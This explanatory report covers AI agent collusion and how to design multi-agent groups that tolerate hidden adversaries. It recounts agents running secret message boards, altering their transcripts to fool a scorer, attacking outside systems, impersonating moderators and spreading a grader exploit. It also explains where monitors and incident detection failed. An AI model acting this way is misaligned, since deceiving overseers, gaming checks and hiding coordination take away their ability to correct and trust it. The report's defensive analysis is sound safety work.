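Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The alerts that eventually led to the agents concerned suspicious network and account activity and were not designed to find collusion.

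The responders found the message board on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. OpenAI says the leaders of its incident response didn't see the significance of the agents' communication at the time, and concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. A more sensitive detector would have made little difference, because the responders had seen the evidence and didn't recognise how serious it was.

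OpenAI later ran the review system from its commercial products on transcripts of the incident. In preliminary tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. But these transcripts came from a known attack, so the result doesn't show how often the system would flag harmless work. In another test, the instructions and software used in a commercial product, which the July agents didn't have, reduced the models' tendency to attack outside systems more than 100-fold.

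OpenAI also plans to monitor its models' written reasoning more closely. That would probably have worked well in July, when agents wrote openly about finding the board and breaking the rules, but it may work less well with newer models. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, reports that OpenAI found in its tests a substantial decline in how much its Astra model's reasoning can reveal about misbehaviour.

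### Altered records and unreliable readers

METR had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. At least 96 (about 7%) contained passages the agents had altered. All the alterations METR found were small, obvious tests the agents had made to try to fool the automated scorer. More careful alterations would be harder to find, so METR can't rule out that it missed some.

The transcripts were also too long for people to read. Many ran to millions of tokens (words and word fragments), so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. These readers made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described something an agent had done without making clear that it was deceptive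 or malicious. METR didn't catch any reader lying, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed.

METR's account is more reliable on the size of the group than on the agents' motives or the finding that they rarely tried to deceive people. The size is based largely on simple text searches of the records, while the other findings depend more on the AI readers. METR suspects that these readers were too charitable to the agents and may also have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was.

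Forlini's article shows that the two investigations differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI's report describes agents that wanted to find or steal solutions. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents already had the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the scorer. A monitor that checked only for copied answers might therefore have missed the purpose of most of the agents' work.

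The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the material dated from 7 July or later. They weren't asked to examine the earlier message boards, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's safeguards or its response. They couldn't query the internal model because OpenAI had withdrawn it even from its own researchers.

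OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. On the first visit, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much broader set, and METR substantially revised its findings. METR estimates that the final set covers a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board.

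### A second message board

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 4 September 2026) describes about 18,000 posts that agents had left on public websites, mostly on a nearly abandoned German-language wiki. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. They had to answer a series of questions by looking up information online, often with only about a minute for each question after the first. They were allowed to read websites but not to write on them.

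Von Arx and colleagues use "collude" to mean that the agents cooperated to get an advantage on their task in a way their developers hadn't intended. This definition is broader than the one used by Rose and colleagues, which requires a harmful action. The agents clearly meet the broader definition, since they shared answers and ways around their restrictions. They also impersonated the wiki's moderators.

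The collusion developed gradually. The first posts on the wiki, on 24 May, were lists of useful links. Activity jumped on 16 June, when agents began to address one another directly and work together to cheat. By Murtuza's count, most of the edits contained no messages to other agents, so the total number of posts overstates how much the agents talked to one another.

By 19 June the site's administrator was deleting the agents' pages, two days before the first visit from internet addresses linked to OpenAI. On 22 June the agents abruptly stopped, apart from a few edits in early July. Von Arx and colleagues infer from this that OpenAI had discovered the board and probably intervened. They believe these agents were separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face. But the researchers could see only what the agents posted, not the private reasoning that METR had, so their evidence about motives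 is weaker.

Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, emphasises that outside researchers found the board by searching the open web. The public learned of it that way, but someone at OpenAI had probably noticed it in June. Nolan writes that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees.

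OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September, after the Reuters report. According to Nolan, it described the behaviour as misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed, but didn't say when it had learned of the incident. It also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents, and promised that within weeks it would publish a framework for reporting them. Calcalist quotes OpenAI as saying that its own disclosure practices "need to expand for this new phase of model capabilities".

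### A cheat that other agents reported

Agents at Google DeepMind did object to cheating. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, describes an experiment in which 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro had to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The researchers wanted to see how a large group collaborates and hadn't set out to study cheating.

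The agents had a public bulletin board, direct messages and a shared library. Every proof that passed the automatic grader went into the library for the other agents to study. The prompt forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect it, but only the grader enforced this rule.

In the first 57 minutes, the group honestly solved 37 of the problems. Then one stuck agent found a flaw in the grader. Its cheat spread through the library, and within 27 minutes the group had gone through all the problems. 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter responded by auditing other agents' work, boycotting or filing complaints.

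More agents objected than cheated, and their complaints left a record that a human or a monitor could have used. But the agents could not stop the cheat from spreading, because the grader alone decided which proofs to accept, and each accepted cheat went into the library as an example for everyone. In Vaid's experiments, too, warnings helped much less once the system had accepted a cheat.

An honest majority couldn't help much in this set-up because the group didn't vote on whether a proof was valid. Up to 86 agents didn't cheat, but a single accepted cheat was enough to use up a problem.

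The group's speed could have provided a warning without any reports. The group averaged about 92 seconds each on its first 37 solutions. If 34 problems were left when the cheat appeared, the group got through them at one every 48 seconds. Progress should normally slow once the easier problems are gone, so a sudden near-doubling of speed would have been a good reason to inspect the latest proofs.

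It isn't clear why DeepMind's agents complained when none of the 1,200 at OpenAI told a human. DeepMind's agents ran on a different model, had been warned against cheating and could object on a board the researchers had provided. At OpenAI, using the board was a violation, so an agent that reported it might have had to reveal its own part. The experiment is also weak evidence about whether agents would report a hidden adversary, because the cheats were in a library that everyone could read.

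### A coalition against the operator

In the two OpenAI cases, the coalition acted against the operator rather than a loyal team. The agents recruited openly and welcomed newcomers, unlike the mafia, who hide their membership from the citizens. The group's members knew what it was doing, while OpenAI did not.

Methods for finding a traitor can fail badly in such a group. If the agents on the message board had judged one another's loyalty, they could have vouched for fellow attackers, and pairwise elimination would probably have certified an attacker as loyal. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the test never joined the board, but they had no contact with it, so they had nothing to report.

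Detectors that look for agents that behave differently from the rest of their group, such as BlindGuard and the scan statistic, might have flagged the agent that refused to collude. To detect the collusion, an operator would have to compare the whole group with honest runs from elsewhere.

However, open recruitment also makes a coalition easier to find. A monitor that could read the agents' messages or reasoning would only have needed to recognise that agents meant to work alone were talking to one another, without decoding anything or working out which side each agent was on.

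DeepMind's case falls in between. The researchers had told the agents to collaborate, and most of the agents didn't cheat. Those that did may have copied a method from the library without agreeing on anything. They could still count as colluders under the definition that Rose and colleagues used, because the library connected them and they all took a harmful action.

### The response of regulators

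The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Nolan gives the deadline as 15 days, or two days for the most severe cases. On 7 September, a European Commission spokesperson confirmed that the Commission had received OpenAI's report on the wiki but wouldn't say when. According to Nolan, no US law requires OpenAI to disclose such incidents.

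The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) called the Commission's response an investigation, but the Commission hadn't opened formal proceedings by early December. In October it had sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. Two days later, Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent the requests and was still assessing the replies.

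The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but the AI Act may be difficult to apply to these cases because it exempts research, and the incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers disputed whether the Act applies to them. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

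## Designing agent groups that tolerate hidden adversaries

OpenAI's responders saw the agents' message board two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and didn't recognise what it meant. A group that relies on someone catching its disloyal members in time is fragile. Its designers can also limit the harm a disloyal member can do, even if nobody identifies it. They can change how the group votes, which models it runs on, who controls shared resources and what happens to agents that break the rules.

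### How many approvals to require

Suppose two of the five code reviewers are saboteurs, and each loyal reviewer independently misses 10% of flaws and rejects 5% of good changes (both rates are invented for illustration). The saboteurs can either approve every flawed change or try to stop the company's work by rejecting every good one.

| Approvals needed | Flawed changes accepted if saboteurs always approve | Good changes blocked if saboteurs always reject | Good changes blocked with five loyal reviewers |
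|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three of five | 27.1% | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| Four of five | 2.8% | 100% | 2.3% |
| All five | 0.1% | 100% | 22.6% |

Under majority voting, the saboteurs can get a flaw approved if at least one of the three loyal reviewers misses it. If each loyal reviewer independently has a 10% chance of missing the flaw, the probability of this is $1-0.9^3=27.1\%$. Under a unanimity rule, all three would have to miss it, but a single saboteur could veto everything.

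If a change needs $k$ approvals from $n$ reviewers, $s$ saboteurs can on their own force it through when $s\ge k$ and block it when $s>n-k$. With two saboteurs among five reviewers, requiring three approvals is the only rule that prevents both. Adding two loyal reviewers means that requiring three, four or five approvals would prevent both. If four of the seven must approve, the saboteurs get 8.1% of flawed changes accepted and block 2.3% of good ones.

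Blocking does less damage if a rejected change goes to a human instead of being dropped, and an agent that rejects everything soon attracts attention. A company that fears flaws more than delays might therefore require approval from four of five agents and pay for the extra human reviews.

The stricter rules depend heavily on the reviewers making independent errors. If the three loyal reviewers are copies that always make the same mistakes, 10% of flawed changes get through under all three rules. With independent errors, 27.1% get through under majority voting and 0.1% under unanimity.

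### Voting before talking

Reviewers can also lose their independence by talking to one another. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), 25 agents with different personas discussed contested topics for ten rounds. In a matched run, the same agents each saw only their own earlier replies. The groups lost more diversity than the solo agents and ended up more extreme. In 53 runs, every agent that held a position finished on the same side. These agents ran on small models and discussed opinions, so reviewers with code to test may be harder to sway.

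A group can protect its first judgements by having all agents commit to their votes before any vote becomes visible. Each agent adds a long random string to its vote and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the two. Once all the fingerprints are published, the agents reveal their votes and strings, and anyone can check that these match the fingerprints. Without the random string, an observer could compute the fingerprints of "accept" and "reject" and see which one the agent had published. A server that withholds the votes until all are in also works if everyone trusts its operator.

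*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) found that conformity tended to increase in four of six models when voting was public. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that early speakers can anchor a discussion and suggests a random or rotating order. None of this evidence comes from groups with saboteurs, so it is an inference that private voting or a varied speaking order would help against a deliberate attempt to sway the vote.

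When votes are sealed, a reviewer that has found the flaw can't warn the others before they vote. The group could vote, discuss and vote again, keeping the first votes on record so that the operator can see which reviewers changed sides and after whose argument. Sealing the vote doesn't protect against saboteurs that agreed in advance how to vote.

### Why copies of one model add little

Part of a model's error on a question is the same every time, and part varies from one run to the next. Call the fixed part $b$ and the variance of the rest $\sigma^2$. If $N$ copies answer separately and the group averages their answers, the expected squared error is

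$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{N}.$$

With $b=4$ and $\sigma=3$, a single copy has a typical error of 5. Five copies reduce it to 4.2, and no number of copies can bring it below 4.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured both random and shared error using questions that ask for rough estimates of quantities. Once a model's average error on each question was subtracted, the remaining errors of two copies were almost uncorrelated (−0.010 to 0.032), so averaging removes the random error. But the average errors of different models had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with measures less sensitive to extreme questions. Errors weren't clearly more alike within a model family than across families, so buying a model from a second company may not remove the shared error.

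Majority voting has a similar limit. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that, as a group adds copies of a model, its accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. Suppose each copy independently notices one kind of flaw 80% of the time and another kind 40% of the time. A majority of five copies would notice the first kind 94% of the time but the second only 32% of the time. A very large group would almost always notice the first kind and almost never the second. A larger group would therefore be less likely to catch a saboteur that knew which flaws the model usually misses.

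Using different models helps, but less than their number suggests. Kohli's nine judges were worth little more than two independent votes, and five of them were already worth 1.96. At the same average correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most about 2.6. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct answers.

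Sometimes every model in a group is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 17 models in one comparison failed on 5.2% of a set of maths problems, so no method of choosing among their answers could exceed 94.8% accuracy. More often, at least one model has the right answer but the vote doesn't select it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, while the majority was right on 84.3%.

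Choosing models for their differences modestly reduces a group's wrong answers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups selected for diversity gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks than groups of similar ability. The reduction was about 0.9 per 100 questions on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro and 4.3 on the very hard Humanity's Last Exam, where the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 without a majority answer. If a team of reviewers split this way, a human would have more work, but the team would make fewer confident mistakes.

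### An honest outsider in a compromised team

Including a different model in a group may be more valuable when one member is hostile. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, had three agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over five rounds. The adversary argued for a plausible wrong answer. The researchers counted how often at least one honest agent ended up wrong on questions that all the honest agents had initially answered correctly.

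| Honest agents and questions | No adversary | Adversary added | Adversary, with one honest agent replaced by gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard maths | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard maths | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The outsider helped in all three cases. However, gpt-oss-120b is one of the honest agents in the last column, so the improvement may be partly due to that model being good at these questions and hard to talk out of a correct answer. A weaker outsider from a different family might not help as much.

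Mixing different models also protects less against collusion than against mistakes. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) recommends it because copies of the same model are more likely to settle on the same strategy, and cites a study in which diversity reduced collusion. But in the market experiment described below, pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of copies.

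### Choosing the answer closest to the others

When agents write reports or plans, the group can't choose an answer simply by counting votes. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) proposes SecMAS, a rule that selects the answer most similar to a large share of the others. It converts each answer into an embedding and measures its similarity to every other answer. In a group of $m$ agents with at most $f$ hostile ones, SecMAS adds up each answer's similarities to its $m-f-2$ nearest neighbours and selects the answer with the highest total.

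In the tests, two of ten agents were hostile and coordinated their answers. Their attacks succeeded in almost no tasks when SecMAS combined the agents' answers, even when the attacker knew its rule for doing so. Under other ways of combining answers, attacks succeeded in up to 100% of tasks.

The rule's mathematical guarantee holds only if $m>2f+1$, which is slightly stricter than requiring an honest majority. A group of five reviewers that includes two saboteurs doesn't meet this condition. Each answer would have only one neighbour, so the two saboteurs could win by giving matching answers. The guarantee is also loose. With ten agents, two of them hostile, it allows the chosen answer to be about ten times as far from the correct one as the honest answers are.

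SecMAS discards unusual answers by design. If nine reviewers miss a flaw and the tenth finds it, the tenth reviewer's report will lose.

### Supervisors that switch models off

Yang, Ding and colleagues tested three defences on the teams described earlier, in which a malicious model joined five small Qwen models. One defence needs no supervisor. In debating teams, the models vote to exclude suspicious members before they start. In routed teams, the program either picks at random between the two most suitable models or uses the second when its confidence in the first is low. The other two defences use an outside supervisor, either a language model acting as judge or a *reward model*, which is trained to score answers. The supervisor scores each model's first answer and switches off the lowest-scoring models.

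Teams with a supervisor reached 96.8% of their original performance on average, about 4.5 percentage points more than teams without one. Safety tests were harder, and the average on one of them was about 89%. The table gives scores on that test when the malicious model had shifted activations.

| Team | Before the malicious model joined | No defence | No supervisor | Judge | Reward model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
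| Routing by a language model | 56.8% | 41.0% | 42.4% | 56.9% | 54.9% |
| Routing by a graph network | 61.3% | 16.8% | 49.0% | 48.4% | 49.2% |
| Debate | 29.8% | 20.0% | 36.5% | 36.5% | 37.3% |
| Written feedback | 29.6% | 19.9% | 31.9% | 30.4% | 29.1% |

A defence looks better when its results are reported as a percentage of original performance than as a percentage of the loss recovered. In one case, a model trained on reversed rewards lowered a routed team's performance from 56.8% to 36.8%, and the reward model brought it back to 54.1%. The team was then at 95% of its original performance but had recovered about 87% of what it had lost.

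Some teams did better with a defence than they had before the malicious model joined. The feedback team's score on programming problems rose from 64.3% to 87.9% with the judge. Switching off the lowest scorers probably also removed weak honest models, so these figures reflect both protection from sabotage and ordinary quality control.

A defence can also lower performance more than the attack does. On the same programming problems, the malicious model lowered one routed team's score from 89.3% to 83.6%. The defence, choosing at random between the two best models, lowered it further, to 72.1%.

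### Shared records and private channels

Nakamura and colleagues tested two measures that don't require replacing or outvoting any agent. One was to check claims against a shared record. In the meeting task, where adversaries lie about a colleague's availability, they put a record of the true availability, which no agent could alter, into every agent's context. Agents believed the false claim in 8 of 40 cases without the record and in none of 40 with it, although the adversaries sent about as many false messages in both conditions.

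With only forty cases, the true rate could still be as high as 7%. The test was also as favourable as possible, because the agents were given the correct answer and didn't have to look it up. A code-review team could similarly check a record to confirm that a change passes its tests, but it couldn't settle from any record whether a design is safe. An adversary that can write to the record can also mislead every agent at once.

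The other test audited a private channel. Two GPT-5.4-Mini agents had instructions to collude in the software-ticket task. A monitor running the same model read their private messages, flagged any agreement about which tasks to claim or leave for each other, and posted its findings on the public board. The researchers ran the task with and without the audit from each of 40 random starting points. The average coalition advantage was 3.799 without the audit and 0.417 with it. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 0.709 to 6.055, so the audit almost certainly helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

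All the audited pairs had instructions to collude, so the test doesn't measure the false-alarm rate. That rate might be high, because the monitor is instructed to flag private agreements about tasks regardless of their effect on others. This would include two honest agents agreeing not to duplicate each other's work. The monitor also has to understand the messages and see every channel the agents use.

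### Agents that control shared resources

The hospital experiment showed that coalitions did better if they included the agent that distributes supplies. Nakamura and colleagues therefore recommend stricter access controls or independent checks for such agents, though they didn't test either.

A simple way to limit the harm hidden adversaries can do is to require two agents to approve each allocation of a resource. If two of a company's five agents are disloyal and it picks one at random to control the resource, it picks a disloyal one 40% of the time. If two randomly chosen agents must both approve, both are disloyal only 10% of the time. However, at least one is disloyal 70% of the time and can hold up the work by refusing to approve. The company also has to pay for two agents to do one agent's job.

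Certified members can improve the trade-off. In the Mafia model, a few players whose loyalty was certain were enough to turn the game in the citizens' favour. In code review, the company could require three approvals, including one from a certified reviewer. With two saboteurs that approve every flaw, the share of flawed changes accepted falls from 27.1% to 10%, because the certified reviewer must miss the flaw, whereas before a miss by any of the three loyal reviewers was enough. If the saboteurs reject everything, good changes are no more likely to be blocked than under the ordinary majority rule, which already required all three loyal reviewers to approve.

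Certifying a saboteur by mistake would bring the figure back to 27.1% and give that saboteur a veto over every change. Certification also covers an agent only as it was when checked. A new model version, new instructions or a cheat in the shared record could change its behaviour, so the certificate needs an expiry date.

### A written ban and an enforced one

Designers can also try to make collusion unprofitable. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban on collusion with one backed by penalties. In each run, two agents managed competing firms that made the same two products. Every round, each agent decided how much of each product to make, and the price fell as total output rose. The agents had instructions to maximise profit and couldn't message each other, but they could still collude by dividing the market, with each firm concentrating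 on a different product.

The researchers paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each with a copy of itself and with each of the other two, and ran each of the six pairs 15 times under each of three conditions. In the first, agents had no rules about collusion. In the second, their prompts forbade it. In the third, they faced a public system of penalties. A program without a language model checked the output figures for market division, and its findings could lead to a warning, then a fine, then suspension. Fines rose from 35% to 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A firm that went back to competing could earn credits that reduced its penalties.

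The collusion score runs from 0 to 4 and depends on how far the firms specialised compared with competing ones.

| Rules | Average collusion score | Runs with severe collusion | Firms' combined profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 3.10 | 50.0% | 79,829 |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% | 76,711 |
| Enforced penalties | 1.82 | 5.6% | 66,815 |

The written ban made no reliable difference. The average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini. Enforced penalties lowered the score for all six pairs, but the threat of a penalty didn't stop agents from breaking the rules at least once in most runs. Of the 90 runs, 81 included at least one warning, fine or suspension. The system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines in total, but only 12 suspensions.

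Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the effect with a condition for deterrence,

$$pS\ge\Delta\pi,$$

where $p$ is the chance that evidence of collusion leads to a penalty, $S$ is the expected cost of the penalty, and $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion earns an extra 20 and leads to a penalty a quarter of the time, the penalty has to cost at least 80.

The experiment doesn't fully show how much collusion the penalties prevented, because the program penalised specialisation and concentration, the same two things the collusion score measures. Agents could have learned to keep those figures low while limiting competition in some other way, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds. The agents' lower profits suggest, however, that they did compete more. The penalised agents also received a notice every round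 with their status and advice on how to recover, so the feedback may have helped as well as the fines.

### Can leniency work on an agent?

As well as fining cartels, competition authorities offer *leniency*, which Idowu and colleagues describe as letting the first member to confess escape punishment. Each member then has to worry that another will confess first. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

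Under one proposal for AI agents, the first agent to stop colluding and hand over its logs would avoid a penalty, and agents that report later would get less leniency. In a related proposal for pricing agents, a platform guarantees the revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but pays only if the others retaliate. If sellers believe the promise, they race to undercut one another and the platform never has to pay.

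Leniency depends on the colluder still being around to be punished and caring about the punishment. A firm keeps its money and reputation from year to year, whereas many agents exist for only one task. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can copy, reset or slightly change an agent so that it escapes its record. Suppose silence is worth 10 to an agent, the chance of getting caught is 50% and the penalty is 40. The expected value of silence is then $10-0.5\times40=-10$, and confessing for immunity is better. If the agent can shed its identity and escape three-quarters of the penalty, the expected value of silence rises to $10-0.5\times10=5$.

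Penalties may work even on agents without lasting interests. The agents in the market experiment responded to penalties because they were instructed to maximise profit and the fines reduced it. Leniency might also work on such agents while the task lasts, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues didn't include it. A penalty during training can change an agent's later behaviour by changing its weights, even if the agent doesn't care about its future.

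A saboteur that only wants a flaw accepted has little reason to confess in exchange for immunity, since confessing would defeat its purpose. Agents that drift into collusion may not think of what they are doing as collusion, in which case they have nothing to confess. For these agents, an easy way to report a problem may matter more than a reward. DeepMind's agents complained about cheating without any promise of leniency.

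Rewards for reporting also create new ways to cheat. Agents could accuse innocent colleagues, take turns colluding and confessing, or punish those that report them. Idowu and colleagues recommend verifying reports, but that can take a lot of work when the evidence is an agent's own account.

Leniency seems most promising for the companies that supply the agents, because these companies have money, reputations and contracts to lose. A customer could offer better terms to a supplier that reports a problem with its own agent before anyone else finds it.

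Random audits don't need the agents' cooperation. Idowu and colleagues recommend combining them with audits triggered by suspicious results, so that agents can't predict when they will be audited. An auditor can also replay an interaction with some of the messages removed and see whether the coordination continues. Idowu and colleagues propose responding more severely as the evidence gets stronger, first by watching the suspected agents more closely, then by restricting their communication, and finally by excluding them.

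### What to do after an alarm

An operator can recheck a suspected agent, isolate it from its colleagues, repair it or remove it.

| Response | Cost if the agent is loyal | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck | Time and computation | The saboteur behaves well during the check |
| Isolate | Colleagues miss its findings | They still have its earlier messages |
| Repair | It may lose useful parts of its answer | The hidden goal is still in its weights |
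| Remove | The group loses its skills and its vote | A replacement running the same model has the same goal |

Earlier experiments suggest that milder responses work better when detectors make mistakes. Teams completed more tasks when AcMAS repaired suspected agents than when G-Safeguard isolated them, and removing agents flagged by AgentXposed made programming teams less accurate.

The severity of a response should depend on how often alarms are correct. In the example from the first section, with ten colluding teams in every thousand, 31% of alarms were correct. At that rate, automatic shutdown makes sense only if leaving a colluding team running does more than 2.2 times as much harm as shutting down an honest one. If a second, independent check with the same 45% recall and 1% false-alarm rate also raises an alarm, the chance that the team is colluding rises to about 95%. But the second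 check would miss more than half of the colluding teams that the first had caught, so a clean second result isn't enough reason to stop monitoring a team.

A false accusation can also give the saboteurs more power. If the company wrongly removes one of three loyal reviewers, two loyal reviewers and two saboteurs remain. Because a change still needs three approvals, the saboteurs can block every one. Removing a second loyal reviewer would give the saboteurs a majority. The company can reduce this risk by replacing a suspended reviewer immediately, preferably with a different model, and by never suspending a reviewer automatically when another reviewer accuses it.

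Removing an adversarial agent doesn't undo its work, and Yang and colleagues identify recovery as one of the main gaps in current defences. The agent's false claims can remain in summaries, plans and other agents' memories. To find and correct the affected material, the operator needs a record of where each claim was used. Some actions can't be reversed, so an agent's changes to live systems should wait until any check has finished.

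### Buying an agent from someone else

A company that rents its fifth reviewer can't inspect the reviewer's model, so it has to get some of these protections through the contract and how it connects the agent.

Rules about majorities need a stable way to count members. Yang and colleagues warn that a limit on the share of hostile agents means little if agents can create new ones and nobody has decided whether those count. If one saboteur among five agents could add three voting copies of itself, it would control four of the eight votes. The company should therefore give each supplier a fixed number of votes. It should also treat all of a supplier's agents as a possible coalition, because whoever controls one may control them all.

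The agent also needs an identity that persists across software updates. Idowu and colleagues describe how a developer could change a penalised model by 1%, rename it and start again with a clean record. A contract can tie the record to the supplier, require notice of any change to the model or its standing instructions, and require the new version to pass the acceptance tests again. The buyer could also let each new version work on low-risk changes before giving it a vote on important ones.

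Idowu and colleagues recommend default logging of messages with their times and recipients, actions such as tool calls, and anything an agent reads from or writes to shared memory. The buyer should record whatever crosses its own systems, since the supplier's logs are only the supplier's account. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used a log that allowed new entries but no changes to old ones, along with a cryptographic fingerprint of the rules in force. A similar log would let both sides check later which rules applied when the buyer penalised an agent, but it couldn't prove that an entry was true when written.

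Giving everyone full access would create new risks. Yang and colleagues note that a monitor that sees more can detect more, but it also concentrates sensitive information and control. A supplier may reasonably refuse to show a customer its weights, and the customer may not want to show the supplier its code. As a compromise, the contract could name an independent auditor who can examine the agent's activations and internal logs after an alarm and report only the findings. The team that runs the agents shouldn't set the alarm thresholds, because it benefits when work isn't interrupted.

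Is an unknown agent worth adding at all? Nilayam and colleagues calculate a break-even point from the benefit of an honest newcomer and the harm from a hostile one:

$$q^*=\frac{\text{benefit}}{\text{benefit}+\text{harm}}.$$

Adding the newcomer helps on average if the chance that it is hostile is below $q^*$. Measured by the share of changed answers that became wrong, an honest newcomer helped the Llama team by 53.9 percentage points and a hostile one harmed it by only 0.9, so $q^*$ is about 98%. That figure greatly overstates the risk the team can tolerate, because nearly all of its changes were already for the worse and a hostile newcomer could hardly raise the share. Final accuracy was 42% without a newcomer, 71% with an honest one and 22% with a hostile one, which gives a more cautious $q^*$ of about 59%.

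The 59% figure covers only wrong answers in a debate. A rented reviewer could also leak the company's code, and a single leak might outweigh years of better reviews. The company can reduce these risks by showing the agent only the code it needs and by letting it raise objections without counting its approval towards the three votes. A hostile reviewer could still waste its colleagues' time, but its vote couldn't help pass a flawed change.
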